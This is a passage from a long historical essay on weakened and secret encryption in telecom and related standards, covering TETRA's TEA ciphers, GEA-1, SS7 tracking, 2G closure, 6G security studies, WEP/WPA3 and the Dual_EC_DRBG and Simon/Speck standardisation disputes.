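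But if companies could freely export 40-bit ciphers, export law does not explain why TEA1 had only 32 bits, which gave it 1/256 as many keys as a 40-bit cipher. Nor does the law fully explain who received TEA1. ETSI approved it for general use worldwide, including in Europe, and restricted TEA2 to European public safety bodies and the military. A European port or railway therefore had to use a cipher weakened for foreign sales. GSM's designers had at least given European operators A5/1 and kept A5/2 for export.

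Murgatroyd said 32 bits had "probably" been enough to withstand a search of every key 25 years earlier, then added that he could only assume so. Midnight Blue tested the claim on a 1998 Toshiba laptop running Windows 95, which found the key in twelve and a half hours. That is too slow to follow a conversation live, but fast enough to read a recording from the day before. The test somewhat exaggerates the danger in 1995, because the laptop is a few years newer than the cipher and the researchers could use modern programming techniques. However, a foreign intelligence service would have had much more computing power than a single consumer laptop.

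Even if TEA1 was adequate in 1995, its designers could have predicted that it would not stay adequate. Murgatroyd himself told Zetter that computing power had doubled every 18 months. At that rate, a cipher loses about 17 bits of security in 25 years, and TEA1 started with only 32. Radio networks for railways and power grids stay in service for decades. An expiry date would have let ETSI defend the original choice and still move customers off the cipher in time.

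The defence is weakest on what buyers knew. The spokeswoman told Zetter that vendors were aware of the reduction and could have advised customers on precautions. Murgatroyd argued that customers are responsible for checking that a product is secure enough for them, and that having several ciphers should have made it clear that some were stronger than others. But he agreed that this was difficult with a private algorithm and confirmed that the real key length was not public.

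Zetter pointed out that a salesperson would show a power company only the radios it was allowed to buy, so the company might never hear of TEA2 or TEA3. Murgatroyd accepted this. Vendors also had little reason to disclose that an advertised 80-bit key was really a 32-bit one, and the confidentiality agreement gave them a reason not to. Midnight Blue found that nobody had issued a clear and prominent warning in the decades TEA1 was in use.

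Zetter counted at least two dozen users of TEA1 in critical infrastructure in the United States alone, including electric utilities, an oil refinery, three international airports and an East Coast transit system (*Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms*). Bart Jacobs, a professor of computer security at Radboud University in the Netherlands, told Dutch television that governments and large companies shared the blame because they should have insisted on open systems. His criticism is fair for a ministry with its own cryptographers, but a small water company could hardly have negotiated the terms of a European standard.

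GPRS customers were no better informed. Readers of ETSI's 1998 report could learn that export rules affected the strength of GEA-1, but not by how much. Håvard Raddum, a Norwegian member of the team that broke the cipher, told Vice that millions of users had apparently been poorly protected for years to meet political requirements.

ETSI also objected to the word "backdoor". In a joint statement with The Critical Communications Association (TCCA), which represents the TETRA industry, ETSI (2023) said that it had specified TETRA's security with national security agencies and that export regulations determined the strength of the encryption. The American cryptographer Schneier (2023), in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, replied that this was "the very definition of a backdoor". Jansen rejects the term because the reduction was visible in the design documents.

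The disagreement is about whom a weakness must be hidden from. Manufacturers and governments could see this one, but the people relying on the radios could not. What the weakness is called makes no practical difference to a railway that believed it had bought 80-bit encryption.

ETSI and TCCA said they knew of no attacks on working networks. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because someone who records encrypted radio traffic and decrypts it later leaves no trace. Murgatroyd conceded to Zetter that an intelligence agency would not report its own successes. Midnight Blue had seen some indications that attackers had targeted TETRA systems for interception, but no hard evidence that anyone had used these flaws.

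### A ban that nobody checked

The specification has prohibited GEA-1 in phones since 2013, two years after Nohl and Melette demonstrated their attack. Beierle and colleagues tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018 and found that all of them still supported GEA-1. The phones were two iPhones and one model each from Samsung, Huawei, Nokia's licensee HMD and OnePlus, with radio chips from five suppliers.

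Few networks would have asked them to use it. Beierle and colleagues cite a survey of 100 operators around the world, which recorded the option each one preferred for GPRS:

| Option | Operators that preferred it |
|---|---|
| GEA-3, based on the published cipher KASUMI | 58 |
| No encryption | 38 |
| GEA-2 | 4 |
| GEA-1 | 0 |

By 2021, the 38 operators without encryption exposed far more traffic than GEA-1 did. The cipher could still do some harm, because GPRS had inherited the weakness that made A5/2 dangerous to everyone. A phone that supported GEA-1 could expose traffic it had sent earlier under GEA-3, at least on networks that still used GSM's one-way authentication. The risk to a typical user was small by then, since most data travelled over 4G and most websites encrypted their connections. In the early 2000s few websites did, so anyone who broke GEA-1 could have read almost everything.

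Nobody seems to have defied the ban deliberately. Chip makers probably carried the old code from one product to the next because no customer complained and no laboratory checked for it. Conformance tests usually check that required features work, so a phone that also contains a prohibited cipher still passes them, and its owner notices nothing on a network that never selects the cipher.

The GSMA had backed a certification test to confirm that A5/2 was absent, but there was no equivalent test for GEA-1 until Beierle and colleagues reported their findings through the GSMA's disclosure programme. The GSMA then notified the chip and phone makers, along with Apple and Google, and took the matter to the Global Certification Forum. The forum added two tests to confirm that GEA-1 was absent, one in the laboratory and one on live networks, which became available for certification in January 2021.

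The forum added a test for compliance with the ban eight years after the ban, but only a few months after the researchers' report. The exact date of the report is not public, but the paper cites material consulted in October 2020. The test required no new technology, so the forum could have added it in 2013.

Phones already on sale needed a software update from their makers. Beierle and colleagues also asked ETSI to remove GEA-2, which the specification still required phones to support. They expected this to take longer because it meant changing the specification. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum, ETSI decided that future smartphones should no longer support GEA-2.

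### New TETRA ciphers and an argument about secrecy

TEA1 was harder to remove than GEA-1 because networks relied on it. Meijer and colleagues concluded that nobody could repair it without breaking compatibility with existing radios. A network could switch to another cipher only by updating or replacing every device, and there was no secure way to run both ciphers during the change. The researchers asked ETSI to lift the restrictions on TEA2 so that TEA1's users could switch to it.

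ETSI had already begun work on replacements in 2019, and it published the new standards in October 2022 with three new ciphers. TEA5 replaces TEA2 for European emergency services, TEA6 replaces TEA3 for friendly services elsewhere, and TEA7 replaces TEA1 for industry. ETSI formed a special committee for the work instead of using SAGE again. Murgatroyd said the revision also dealt with three flaws that ETSI did not know about until Midnight Blue reported them.

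ETSI intended to keep the new ciphers secret too. Murgatroyd told Zetter that governments had strongly recommended secrecy, and that ETSI's board had accepted national security as the reason when it set up the committee, without any objection that he knew of. Zetter asked whether ETSI could decide on its own to publish them. Murgatroyd said that it could, and that he did not know why it didn't.

Murgatroyd also argued that secrecy had done little damage, because every flaw except TEA1's lay in the protocol, which was public. He was right about one of the worst flaws, which Meijer and colleagues say researchers could have found without the secret ciphers. But they suspect that the system's closed nature discouraged people from looking. Two other flaws, in how TETRA disguises radios' identities and how it authenticates them, became visible only after Meijer's team had recovered the secret algorithms.

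The interview drew criticism from security experts, customers and some of ETSI's own members. By October the TETRA committee was seeking consensus on publication and planned to vote on the 26th if it could not reach one. In November ETSI (2023) announced that the committee had reached full consensus to publish all seven ciphers and both sets of authentication algorithms. Operators, manufacturers and governments had attended the meeting. ETSI published the algorithms in 2024.

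This was very quick for a standards body. Publication was easy for the members, since no radio had to change and Midnight Blue had already released TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3 in August. The decision mattered most for the new ciphers, which outsiders could now study before many networks had adopted them. ETSI gave this reason, and noted that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s. In 1999, SA3 had argued for publishing the 3G ciphers, which SAGE had designed. The TETRA committee reached the same view 24 years later, only after a public embarrassment.

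However, the cipher ETSI gave industry is not full strength. According to 38C3's summary, TEA7 takes a 192-bit key but offers only 56 bits of security. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 56-bit threshold probably explains this limit. Unlike with TEA1, an official statement disclosed the reduced strength, so a power company can take it into account. At a billion keys a second, one machine would need more than two years to try every 56-bit key, but a hundred would need about eight days.

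### The doubt about TEA3

Meijer and colleagues also found that one component of TEA3, the cipher for emergency services outside Europe, had a property they had not seen in any well-studied, unbroken cipher. The property looked like a copying error, but they could not tell whether it was one or what it implied. They advised against using TEA3 until someone had examined it properly.

In its July 2023 statement, ETSI welcomed the fact that the research had found "no weaknesses in the TEA2 and TEA3 algorithms following extensive analysis". But the researchers had described their work on TEA3 as preliminary and had left a full analysis for the future. A police force that read only ETSI's statement would have missed the researchers' advice.

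Murgatroyd said he had asked the British government's cryptographers, who confirmed the anomaly but told him it did not affect the cipher's strength. Zetter was unimpressed, because a government that could exploit a weakness would have no reason to admit it. A cryptographer she did not name thought the component "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and expected a published attack within six months to a year. Gregor Leander of Ruhr University Bochum, who had worked on GEA-1, examined the component with his team. He called its design very poor but saw no way to exploit it.

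So far Leander's judgment has held up better. In December 2024, 17 months after that prediction, Midnight Blue reported progress in analysing TEA3 but no full attack. The researchers also saw a similarity between TEA3's odd feature and the design of its successor, TEA6. The question is still open, but anyone with the skill can now work on it, whereas before 2023 customers had to rely on assurances from ETSI and the governments that advised it.

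### The recommended remedy had its own short key

For organisations that could not stop using TEA1, ETSI and TCCA recommended end-to-end encryption, an extra layer that only the receiving radio can remove. Midnight Blue also listed it as a remedy, but its researchers called for study of the end-to-end encryption products, which were as secret as the ciphers had been. Intelligence agencies, special forces and covert police units use these products.

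The firm did the study itself, recovering the end-to-end encryption from a popular Sepura radio, and presented the results in August 2025. WHY2025's *The WHY, the How, the What. An assessment of TETRA End-to-end* (2025), the summary of a talk at a Dutch hacker camp, describes a variant that the designers intentionally weakened by cutting its 128-bit key to 56 bits. The researchers could also insert false voice traffic into a protected channel.

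| Encryption | Key length on paper | Effective key length | How the effective length became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits | Researchers, 2023 |
| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 40 bits | Researchers, 2021 |
| TEA7 | 192 bits | 56 bits | Official statement, by 2024 |
| TETRA end-to-end encryption, weakened variant | 128 bits | 56 bits | Researchers, 2025 |

The advice to add this layer was still better than nothing, since even the weakened variant has about 16.8 million times as many keys as TEA1. But The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) reports that Midnight Blue had to tell users, including those with other brands of radio, to check whether they had the 56-bit version. Two years after the argument over TEA1, customers still could not assume that their encryption had the key length they had been sold.

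ETSI replied, accurately, that the end-to-end encryption was not part of its standard, that a TCCA group had produced it, and that buyers were free to choose another product. But ETSI and TCCA had issued a joint statement recommending end-to-end encryption as the answer to TEA1, without mentioning that some versions were weaker than others. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* adds that TCCA sets out the scheme in recommendations to manufacturers, usually under strict confidentiality, and that each company's version may differ. Responsibility for informing customers was therefore divided among ETSI, TCCA and the manufacturers, and none of them had clearly taken it on.

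The 2025 research also found that one of the three fixes in the revised standard, which ETSI had considered finished, did not stop the attack it was meant to prevent. The industry expected to issue another fix. In July 2023 Murgatroyd had doubted that an attacker could easily insert false commands into a railway's or power company's radio traffic. In 2025 the researchers demonstrated this kind of attack for industrial control systems. The Hacker News reported no patch for that problem, and operators were advised to encrypt the data separately before sending it.

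Midnight Blue also found that TETRA had the same flaw that Barkan and colleagues had published for GSM in 2003. A TETRA network that supports several ciphers uses the same network key for all of them, so an attacker who breaks TEA1 can also read traffic that other radios on the network have encrypted with TEA2 or TEA3. The firm advised operators to switch off TEA1 and change their keys. The GSMA had similarly chosen to switch off A5/2.

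## 2014 to 2026: old networks and optional protections

In mobile phones, as in TETRA, old technology can undermine newer protections. A phone sold in 2026 has 5G's protections, but almost every model also supports 2G and will use it where that is the network available.

3GPP's service requirements for 5G rule out moving a call from 5G to 2G, or switching from 5G to 2G to make one. But a phone that cannot find 5G looks for 4G and then for anything older, and a 4G network may use 2G for its calls. A subscriber's protection can therefore depend on the oldest network in reach, even when the phone and the subscriber's operator are both up to date.

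A phone on 2G still cannot check that the network is genuine, and it must still follow the network's commands. 3GPP's *Security related network functions* (2024), a recent revision of GSM's security specification, also lets a network require the phone to send the subscriber's permanent identity unencrypted, to recover from faults such as a software failure. The specification calls this "a breach in the provision of the service" and allows it only when necessary, but the phone cannot tell whether it is. The procedure remains more than thirty years after the first GSM networks opened because a network that has lost its records could not otherwise serve its customers.

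### Text messages from a passing car

Criminals exploit this with fake base stations that send text messages, often called SMS blasters. In spring 2014 Chinese police said they had detained more than 1,500 people in a campaign against the devices, which later spread to Europe and South-East Asia. In November 2024 police in Bangkok arrested a man whose van had sent nearly a million fraudulent texts in about three days. In June 2025 a London court sentenced a student to more than a year in prison for driving a similar device around the city that March.

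These texts usually imitate messages from a bank, a delivery firm or a public body and link to a site that collects card details. The operator never carries them, so its spam filters cannot block them and its records do not show who received them. This also means nobody has a reliable figure for the losses, since police know how many texts a seized device sent but not how many recipients paid.

3GPP is preparing a partial answer for 6G. According to its *Table 14.1.1-2 (Enhancements to legacy services & capabilities) Consolidation* (2026), delegates have approved a requirement that operators be able to verify who sent a text and show this to the recipient, perhaps with a brand name or logo. The requirement covers texts from businesses and may cover those between individuals. A fake base station could still deliver unverified texts, so the measure depends on recipients noticing that the verification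 mark is missing.

### SS7, a network of trusted companies

Refusing 2G does not fix a weakness in Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), which international standards bodies first adopted in 1980. Operators exchange SS7 messages to set up calls between networks, deliver texts and keep track of which network is serving a roaming customer. The designers of SS7 assumed that only a small number of telephone companies, many of them state-owned, would ever connect to it, so an operator that receives a message cannot verify who sent it or why.

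Many more companies now have access to the network. Each participant needs an address called a global title, which looks like a phone number. Some operators lease theirs to other businesses, some of which use them for ordinary purposes such as sending appointment reminders, while others sell surveillance.

The public evidence of abuse dates mainly from 2014. That August, The Washington Post reported that companies were selling governments systems that used SS7 to locate phones around the world. In December, the German researchers Nohl, known from the A5/1 break, and Tobias Engel separately demonstrated SS7's weaknesses at a hacker congress in Hamburg. In 2016, Nohl's team tracked a US congressman, Ted Lieu, with his consent for a television programme, knowing only his phone number at the start.

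In 2017 the German operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that criminals had used SS7 to divert the texts that banks send to confirm transfers, and had emptied customers' accounts. The thieves also needed the victims' banking passwords, which they had obtained separately. The texts were supposed to protect customers whose passwords had been stolen.

Tracking is harder to prove because the victim's phone shows nothing. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, reported that in March 2018 someone sent location requests to a yacht captain's phone the day before commandos boarded the yacht and seized his passenger, Princess Latifa of Dubai. Some requests came through leased addresses in the Channel Islands. The reporters could not show that the requests succeeded or that the commandos relied on them. The largest body of evidence is an archive from First Wap, a tracking company based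 in Jakarta. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports analysed it in 2025 and found about 1.5 million records covering more than 14,000 phone numbers, mostly from 2007 to 2014. First Wap denied wrongdoing.

The GSMA issued a code of conduct on leasing global titles in 2023. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, concluded that the industry's own efforts had failed, and in April 2025 it banned UK operators from leasing them. The ban applied to new leases immediately, and existing leases had to end by 22 April 2026, with a few more months for two uses. This removes British global titles from the market, but a surveillance company can still look for an operator in a country without such a rule.

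The US government has mostly asked questions. In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked carriers what they were doing to prevent location tracking through SS7 and its 4G successor, Diameter, and which successful attempts they had seen since 2018. An official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, writing in a personal capacity, told the FCC he believed there had been numerous successful attempts against American networks. In April 2025 Senator Ron Wyden, who had pressed the government on the subject for years, blocked the nomination of a new head of CISA to force the release of a 2022 report on the security of American phone networks.

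Operators can filter suspicious messages, and many do, but they cannot disconnect SS7 while their customers roam on 2G and 3G. 5G added a gateway that authenticates the other operator and protects the messages the two exchange. Both operators need a 5G core network to use it, and they still use the older systems for the rest of their traffic.

### Closing 2G

Switching off 2G everywhere would remove much of the need for SS7, but the dates vary by more than fifteen years.

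| Country | 2G closure, completed or announced |
|---|---|
| Australia | December 2016 to June 2018 |
| Singapore | April 2017 |
| United States | AT&T in January 2017; T-Mobile from February 2025 |
| France | Orange region by region during 2026 |
| Germany | Deutsche Telekom in mid-2028; Vodafone in 2028, but 2030 for connected machines |
| United Kingdom | All operators by 2033 |

In other countries, the end of 2G is further off. In 2023 the Indian operator Jio, which has no 2G network and sells cheap 4G phones, said 250 million people in India still used 2G phones.

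European operators mostly closed 3G first. Germany's did so in 2021, and the UK's began soon afterwards. This was the wrong order for security, since a 3G phone, unlike a 2G phone, can check that its network is genuine. But the old machines used 2G, which also reached places that 3G did not, and operators wanted 3G's radio frequencies for 4G and 5G.

Machines that depend on 2G and 3G are the main obstacle to closing those networks. The UK's National Audit Office warned in 2023 that about seven million smart meters would stop communicating when 2G and 3G closed unless energy companies replaced their communications units. Many lifts use 2G for their emergency phones, and France's lift industry asked for more time. Since 2018, EU rules have required new models of car to call the emergency services automatically after a crash, and the original version of that system works only over 2G and 3G.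 An engineer has to visit each meter or lift, and the operator that wants to close the network seldom pays for the visit.

Closing a 2G network also leaves phones able to use 2G. AT&T no longer offered 2G after January 2017, but its customers' phones still accepted it, whether from a real network abroad or a fake one at home. 3GPP banned A5/2 from new phones, but it has not banned 2G as a whole, because travellers may need it.

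Phone makers have let users decide instead. In 2021, Google added a switch to Android 12 that turns off 2G on phones whose radio hardware allows it, except for emergency calls. In 2023, Apple began turning off 2G in Lockdown Mode, a setting for people at unusual risk that also restricts many other functions. These settings work well for people who live where 4G is everywhere, but a user who forgets about the switch may have no service on a trip to a region with only 2G. Few people know the settings exist, and the likely targets of a fraudulent text are the least likely to look for them.

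### Protections that operators may leave off

Even on 4G and 5G, much of the security depends on how the operator configures the network. For example, a 5G phone needs the home operator's key to conceal a subscriber's identity. According to the GSMA, phones and home networks must both support two ways of concealing the identity. The standard also defines a "null scheme", which sends the identity unencrypted and which the GSMA describes only as "not recommended". A phone uses the null scheme if its SIM holds no key from its operator, so the operator has to provide keys, which may mean replacing older SIM cards.

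Most 5G networks could not conceal subscribers' identities at first. Operators launched 5G quickly by attaching new radio equipment to a 4G core, and phones on such a network register as they would on 4G, with no concealment. In late 2024 Ericsson counted about 320 operators with commercial 5G, and fewer than a fifth of them had a 5G core. Only those operators could conceal identities, and the count does not show how many did.

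Measurements of encryption itself are older and cover few networks. Merlin Chlosta and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum tested twelve 4G networks in five European countries and reported in 2019 that four were misconfigured. Three of these did not enforce encryption and integrity protection. The sample is too small to estimate a worldwide rate, and the networks may have improved since. But the results show that a commercial network can lack a protection that has been mandatory to support for years.

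Some operators have reasons for gaps in their security besides emergency calls or a national ban on encryption. The GSMA warns that a network with only one working cipher may have to turn encryption off if somebody breaks that cipher. Other gaps look more like neglect, and the guidance can confuse even operators that read it. In 2022 it still advised networks to keep GEA-1 active for old devices, nine years after 3GPP agreed to remove the cipher from phones. Its entry on GEA-2 tells manufacturers both to support that cipher and to remove it, apparently because an editor left the old advice beside the new.

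Since 2023, Android has had a setting that makes suitable phones refuse unencrypted connections. Since 2025, Android phones with newer hardware can also warn the user of an unencrypted connection or a request for the permanent identity.

### What 3GPP has settled for 6G

A new generation is the best opportunity to make such protections compulsory, because there is no existing 6G equipment for a strict rule to break. 3GPP first writes study reports, which explore options but are not binding, and then specifications, which manufacturers must follow. In late 2026, almost all 6G security work was still at the study stage.

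The clearest example of finished work is a set of ciphers with 256-bit keys. In May 2026 John Preuß Mattsson, a cryptographer at Ericsson, announced that 3GPP had published the specifications (Preuß Mattsson 2026, *3GPP Publishes Specifications for New High-Performance 256-Bit Algorithms*). SAGE designed three families, based on the ciphers SNOW 5G, AES and ZUC. Each offers encryption, integrity protection, or both in one operation. Nearly all of the design was already public, and outside cryptographers had analysed the method for combining encryption with integrity protection. One of them pointed out that this method is no stronger than the usual one if a system fails to reject repeated messages.

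Ericsson's *Designing 6G security* gives efficiency and simpler design as reasons for this change, which was not forced by a break in the existing encryption. The paper reports no immediate weakness in 128-bit protection. An earlier 3GPP study, which the GSMA summarises, also found no immediate need for longer keys, but predicted that governments would want them.

Export law also matters less than it once did. Preuß Mattsson notes that the UK-based GSMA historically published some of SAGE's algorithms. France, where ETSI and 3GPP's support office are based, has now adopted the Wassenaar Arrangement's exemption for mass-market products, so 3GPP and ETSI plan to publish more specifications, including SAGE's original ones.

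Publishing a cipher does not make it compulsory. An October 2025 draft of 3GPP's *Study on supporting AEAD algorithms* (2025), on using the combined ciphers in 6G, discusses how they would coexist with the older ones. If both remain available, a 6G operator might be able to choose a 128-bit cipher. That would do little harm unless somebody broke the older ciphers, in which case 3GPP would have to remove them from equipment already in use.

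### What SA3 is still studying

SA3 was slow to agree even on what to study. Nokia's *Protecting every carriage of the 6G train* reports that the company condensed members' ideas into 15 possible tasks for the group's August 2025 meeting. The members reached consensus only on endorsing a study with "broad objectives", and left formal approval for later in the year.

The February 2026 draft of 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026) divides the work into seven areas, from the radio link to roaming. One of its goals is to keep the standard lean by "minimizing the adoption of multiple options for the same functionality". Fewer options would give operators fewer chances to make insecure choices. But the goal applies to the whole standard and does not specify which protections 6G will make compulsory. The entries for interim agreements on the key hierarchy and on trust between parts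 of the network are still marked "TBD" (to be determined).

The study could close an old gap in the lower layers of the radio link. Nokia points out that no generation up to and including 5G protects these layers, although 5G uses them for more and more control messages, and that cheap programmable radios have made tampering easier. Nokia wants protection from the start of 6G. The draft lists these messages as an issue and includes a risk analysis, but leaves the requirements blank. The case for acting early is strong, because 3GPP could hardly add such protection once millions of phones were in use. However, some of these messages are very short and urgent, so an integrity code on each one could use a good deal of capacity.

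At the December 2025 plenary on radio, companies also suggested requiring 6G to better protect the signalling that a base station sends to all phones. The requirements agreed there, in 3GPP's *pCR to TR 38.914 v0.2.0 with RAN #110 results for requirements* (2025), do not include the suggestion. SA3 can still take it up, though it never found an acceptable fix for fake broadcasts in 5G.

Quantum computers are a more distant threat to the concealed identity. A sufficiently large one could break the public-key method that hides it, and anyone who had recorded the encrypted identities could then read them. SA3 approved a study of quantum-resistant replacements in May 2025, and the February 2026 draft (3GPP, 2026) contains 16 competing proposals for concealing the identity. Some combine old and new public-key methods, and others rely on secret keys that the SIM and the operator already share.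 The study covers all generations, so its results could also apply to 5G. For most other uses of public-key cryptography, 3GPP depends on internet protocols that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains, and has to wait for that body to update them.

Government agencies are pressing for speed. Germany's BSI, the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, are among the sponsors of 3GPP's *Pseudo-CR on Transition timeline of the PQC study* (2025), a proposal to SA3's October 2025 meeting. Ericsson says the emerging timetable is 2031 for high-priority systems and 2035 for everything else. It also expects the first 6G release to include quantum-resistant cryptography, though this is a supplier's forecast. SA3 had not yet chosen among the 16 proposals in the February draft.

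3GPP has decided little about how 6G will work with older networks. The December 2025 requirements require 6G to let phones move to and from 5G. Several companies wanted the same for 4G, but that was still a proposal at the December meeting. The requirements do not mention 2G or 3G, which suggests that 6G, like 5G, will not hand phones to 2G directly, though a manufacturer could still put a 2G radio in a 6G phone. Slides from April (3GPP, 2026) still listed voice calls and the fallback for emergency calls as under study. Emergency calls have been a reason to keep older networks in every generation so far.

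In March, GCOT (2026), a telecoms coalition of governments including the UK and the US, published principles warning that 6G could inherit problems from older systems and that protection could be uneven where 6G connects to them.

How operators move from 5G to 6G may matter as much to security as what SA3 writes. 3GPP has agreed that 6G must be able to work on its own, but some companies also want a version that depends on 5G, much as early 5G depended on 4G. In September 2026 NGMN (2026), an alliance of operators, urged 3GPP to settle early on one main route. A single route would make it less likely that phones display a 6G symbol while their protection depends on an older core network. According to TelecomTV's *3GPP*, studies of 6G's core protocols are due to finish in September 2027. Microwave Journal reported in June 2026 that 3GPP had agreed a timeline for Release 21, which will contain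 the first 6G specifications.

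## 1997 to 2026: Wi-Fi, web encryption and national cryptography standards

Telephone companies may have a worse security record than other industries for reasons specific to their business. Governments license them and for decades also decided how strong their exported ciphers could be. Other bodies, with different members and rules, wrote the standards for Wi-Fi, web encryption and the US government's cryptography. Comparing these bodies with the mobile ones helps show which faults belong to the telephone industry and which are common in standards work.

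### Wi-Fi's first encryption

IEEE 802.11, a working group of the engineering association IEEE, writes the Wi-Fi standard. Its members join as individuals and earn a vote by attending meetings, although most work for companies that sell Wi-Fi equipment. A trade association, the Wi-Fi Alliance, decides what a product must do to carry the Wi-Fi logo.

The first Wi-Fi standard, published in 1997, included an encryption scheme called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). As its name suggests, WEP was meant to make a radio link as private as a cable, roughly what GSM's designers had promised. WEP keys had 40 or 104 bits, according to *Dragonblood*, Vanhoef and Ronen's slides for a talk on Wi-Fi security. Manufacturers advertised them as 64 and 128 bits by also counting 24 bits that every device transmits unencrypted.

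WEP's design was published, unlike A5/1's, but it still failed because few cryptographers helped write it. In October 2000 Jesse Walker, an Intel engineer in the IEEE group, warned colleagues that WEP would be insecure at any key length. Early in 2001 Goldberg and Wagner, who had broken COMP128, published a list of flaws with Nikita Borisov. That summer Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed how to recover the key.

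In 2003 the Wi-Fi Alliance introduced Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), a stopgap replacement for WEP that most existing equipment could run after a software update. WPA2, which uses AES, followed in 2004, and the IEEE deprecated WEP the same year. From 2006 the Alliance required WPA2 for its logo. The mobile industry had considered a similar combination of measures for GSM in 2003, using separate keys and removing A5/2, but it only removed A5/2.

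A replacement for WEP came quickly, three years after the break, but equipment in shops and homes changed much more slowly. Thieves who stole at least 45 million card numbers from the American retailer TJX reportedly got in through a store still using WEP in 2005. The payment card industry did not ban WEP outright until mid-2010, nine years after the key recovery paper.

### WPA3 and the private guidance

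WPA2 also had a serious flaw, which Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in October 2017. An attacker could make a device reinstall a key it had already used. Academics had published a security proof for that part of WPA2 in 2005, but the proof did not cover when a device installs the key. 3GPP's analysts had made a similar mistake with 3G by leaving the counters out of their analysis.

The Wi-Fi Alliance announced WPA3 in January 2018 and launched it that June. In April 2019 Vanhoef and Eyal Ronen showed that a nearby attacker could learn about a network's password from small differences in how long a device took to process it. Dark Reading's *New Vulnerabilities Found in WP3 WiFi Standard* quotes their complaint that WPA3 "was created without public review".

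WPA3's main new component, a handshake called Dragonfly, had been in an IEEE standard since 2011, and cryptographers had argued about it on public mailing lists. The Wi-Fi Alliance, however, chose Dragonfly for WPA3 and set the rules for certified products in private. Vanhoef and Ronen write that a modest change to the way Dragonfly encodes the password would have prevented most of their attacks. An open review of WPA3 would have been a good opportunity to propose that change.

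The equipment maker Aruba, which employed Dragonfly's designer, Dan Harkins, replied that the flaws in the standard itself were not serious. The Alliance said that only a small number of manufacturers were affected and these had begun to issue patches (WeLiveSecurity, 2019). The researchers agreed that WPA3 was still better than WPA2.

What happened next supports their complaint about secrecy. While the researchers were helping manufacturers with patches, the Alliance wrote private guidance on how to implement WPA3 safely. In it, the Alliance recommended a family of elliptic curves (the mathematical objects the handshake relies on) as safe, although they needed extra precautions. Vanhoef and Ronen found that patched products using these curves were still vulnerable, and they had to run a second round of disclosure in August 2019. The IEEE later adopted a new way of encoding the password.

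Outsiders are still examining the handshake. *What a Mesh* (2026) analyses it formally and proposes patches, which the researchers discussed with Harkins and the IEEE group. This is better than the arrangement in 2018, but it comes eight years after the launch.

### A random number generator nobody should have needed

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes cryptography standards for federal agencies, and much of the world follows them. NIST has produced some of the best cryptography standards, including AES, and one of the worst, Dual_EC_DRBG. A committee produced Dual_EC_DRBG, while AES came from an open contest that began in 1997, in which rival teams attacked one another's designs in public before NIST chose a Belgian one.

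Encryption keys start as random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm generated these numbers using two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Whoever chose the points could have known a secret relationship between them and used it to predict the output. Nobody else could tell from the points whether anyone knew such a relationship.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American secrets and collects foreign ones, contributed the algorithm to X9, a standards committee for the American financial industry. NIST supplied the editor for X9's document and wrote its own version at the same time. The minutes in NIST (2014), the report of an outside review, show that cryptographers raised both the possible backdoor and a statistical bias in the output while the work was still under way. Correcting the bias would also have made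 the backdoor impractical to use.

NIST neither corrected the bias nor dropped the algorithm, which were the obvious responses. It added instructions for generating new points, but recommended the original ones and required them for NIST validation. Its staff told the reviewers that the Defense Department was already using the algorithm in its original form and that they had thought a backdoor unlikely. They said that in hindsight they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have a trapdoor, rather than whether this one did.

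The international standards body ISO adopted the algorithm first, in November 2005 (Ashur and Luykx, *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*). NIST published its standard in June 2006. By then two academic studies had demonstrated the bias, according to cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2014). In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly showed how the backdoor would work.

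NIST left the algorithm in place for six more years. In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had used its influence to get a backdoor into the standard. NIST promptly advised against using the algorithm and removed it from the draft of the revised standard in 2014. More than 50 validated products contained the algorithm, including a widely used software library from the company RSA that used it by default.

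The outside reviewers were not investigators, and they worked only from April to June 2014. NIST had to wait for the NSA to clear the two agencies' correspondence for release, and nobody from the NSA attended the main meeting. The review therefore explains why NIST accepted the algorithm, but not what the NSA intended. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* summarizes the explanation as a lack of expertise and too much trust in the NSA. NIST's own participants had concentrated on the kinds of algorithm they knew well, and Dual_EC_DRBG was not one of them.

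The law required NIST to consult the NSA, and some of the NSA's comments on drafts never entered the public record. The reviewers advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, hold open contests where possible and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. NIST now names the NSA wherever the agency has contributed, and NIST (2015) reported wider changes to its procedures.

Dual_EC_DRBG was a published algorithm, unlike the TETRA ciphers, which stayed weak for decades because customers could not see them. Several people examined Dual_EC_DRBG and raised objections, at least one of them in print, but NIST gave their warnings too little weight.

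### ISO refuses Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices with little computing power. The next year the United States proposed them to ISO, where countries, not companies, vote. ISO defines consensus in the same words as 3GPP.

Two of the ciphers' NSA designers became editors of the proposal, which made them responsible for resolving objections to their own work. Germany and Norway opposed it from the start. Other delegates asked for a design rationale, in which designers usually explain what attacks they tried and how they chose a safety margin. The NSA did not provide one until 2017. The agency claimed that attackers would have to get through at least 25% more of the cipher's steps than anyone had so far managed, but ISO's experts calculated much smaller margins for many versions from the NSA's own figures. Speck's best margin was 18%.

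The NSA attested that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers, and said it had certified the strongest versions for American national security systems. But at a meeting in Berlin in October 2017, its editors refused to say whether they knew of any unpublished attacks. Ashur and Luykx, two critics of the ciphers who were there, recall that when Dual_EC_DRBG came up in the discussions, an NSA delegate said the agency had apologised for it and that it was time to move on.

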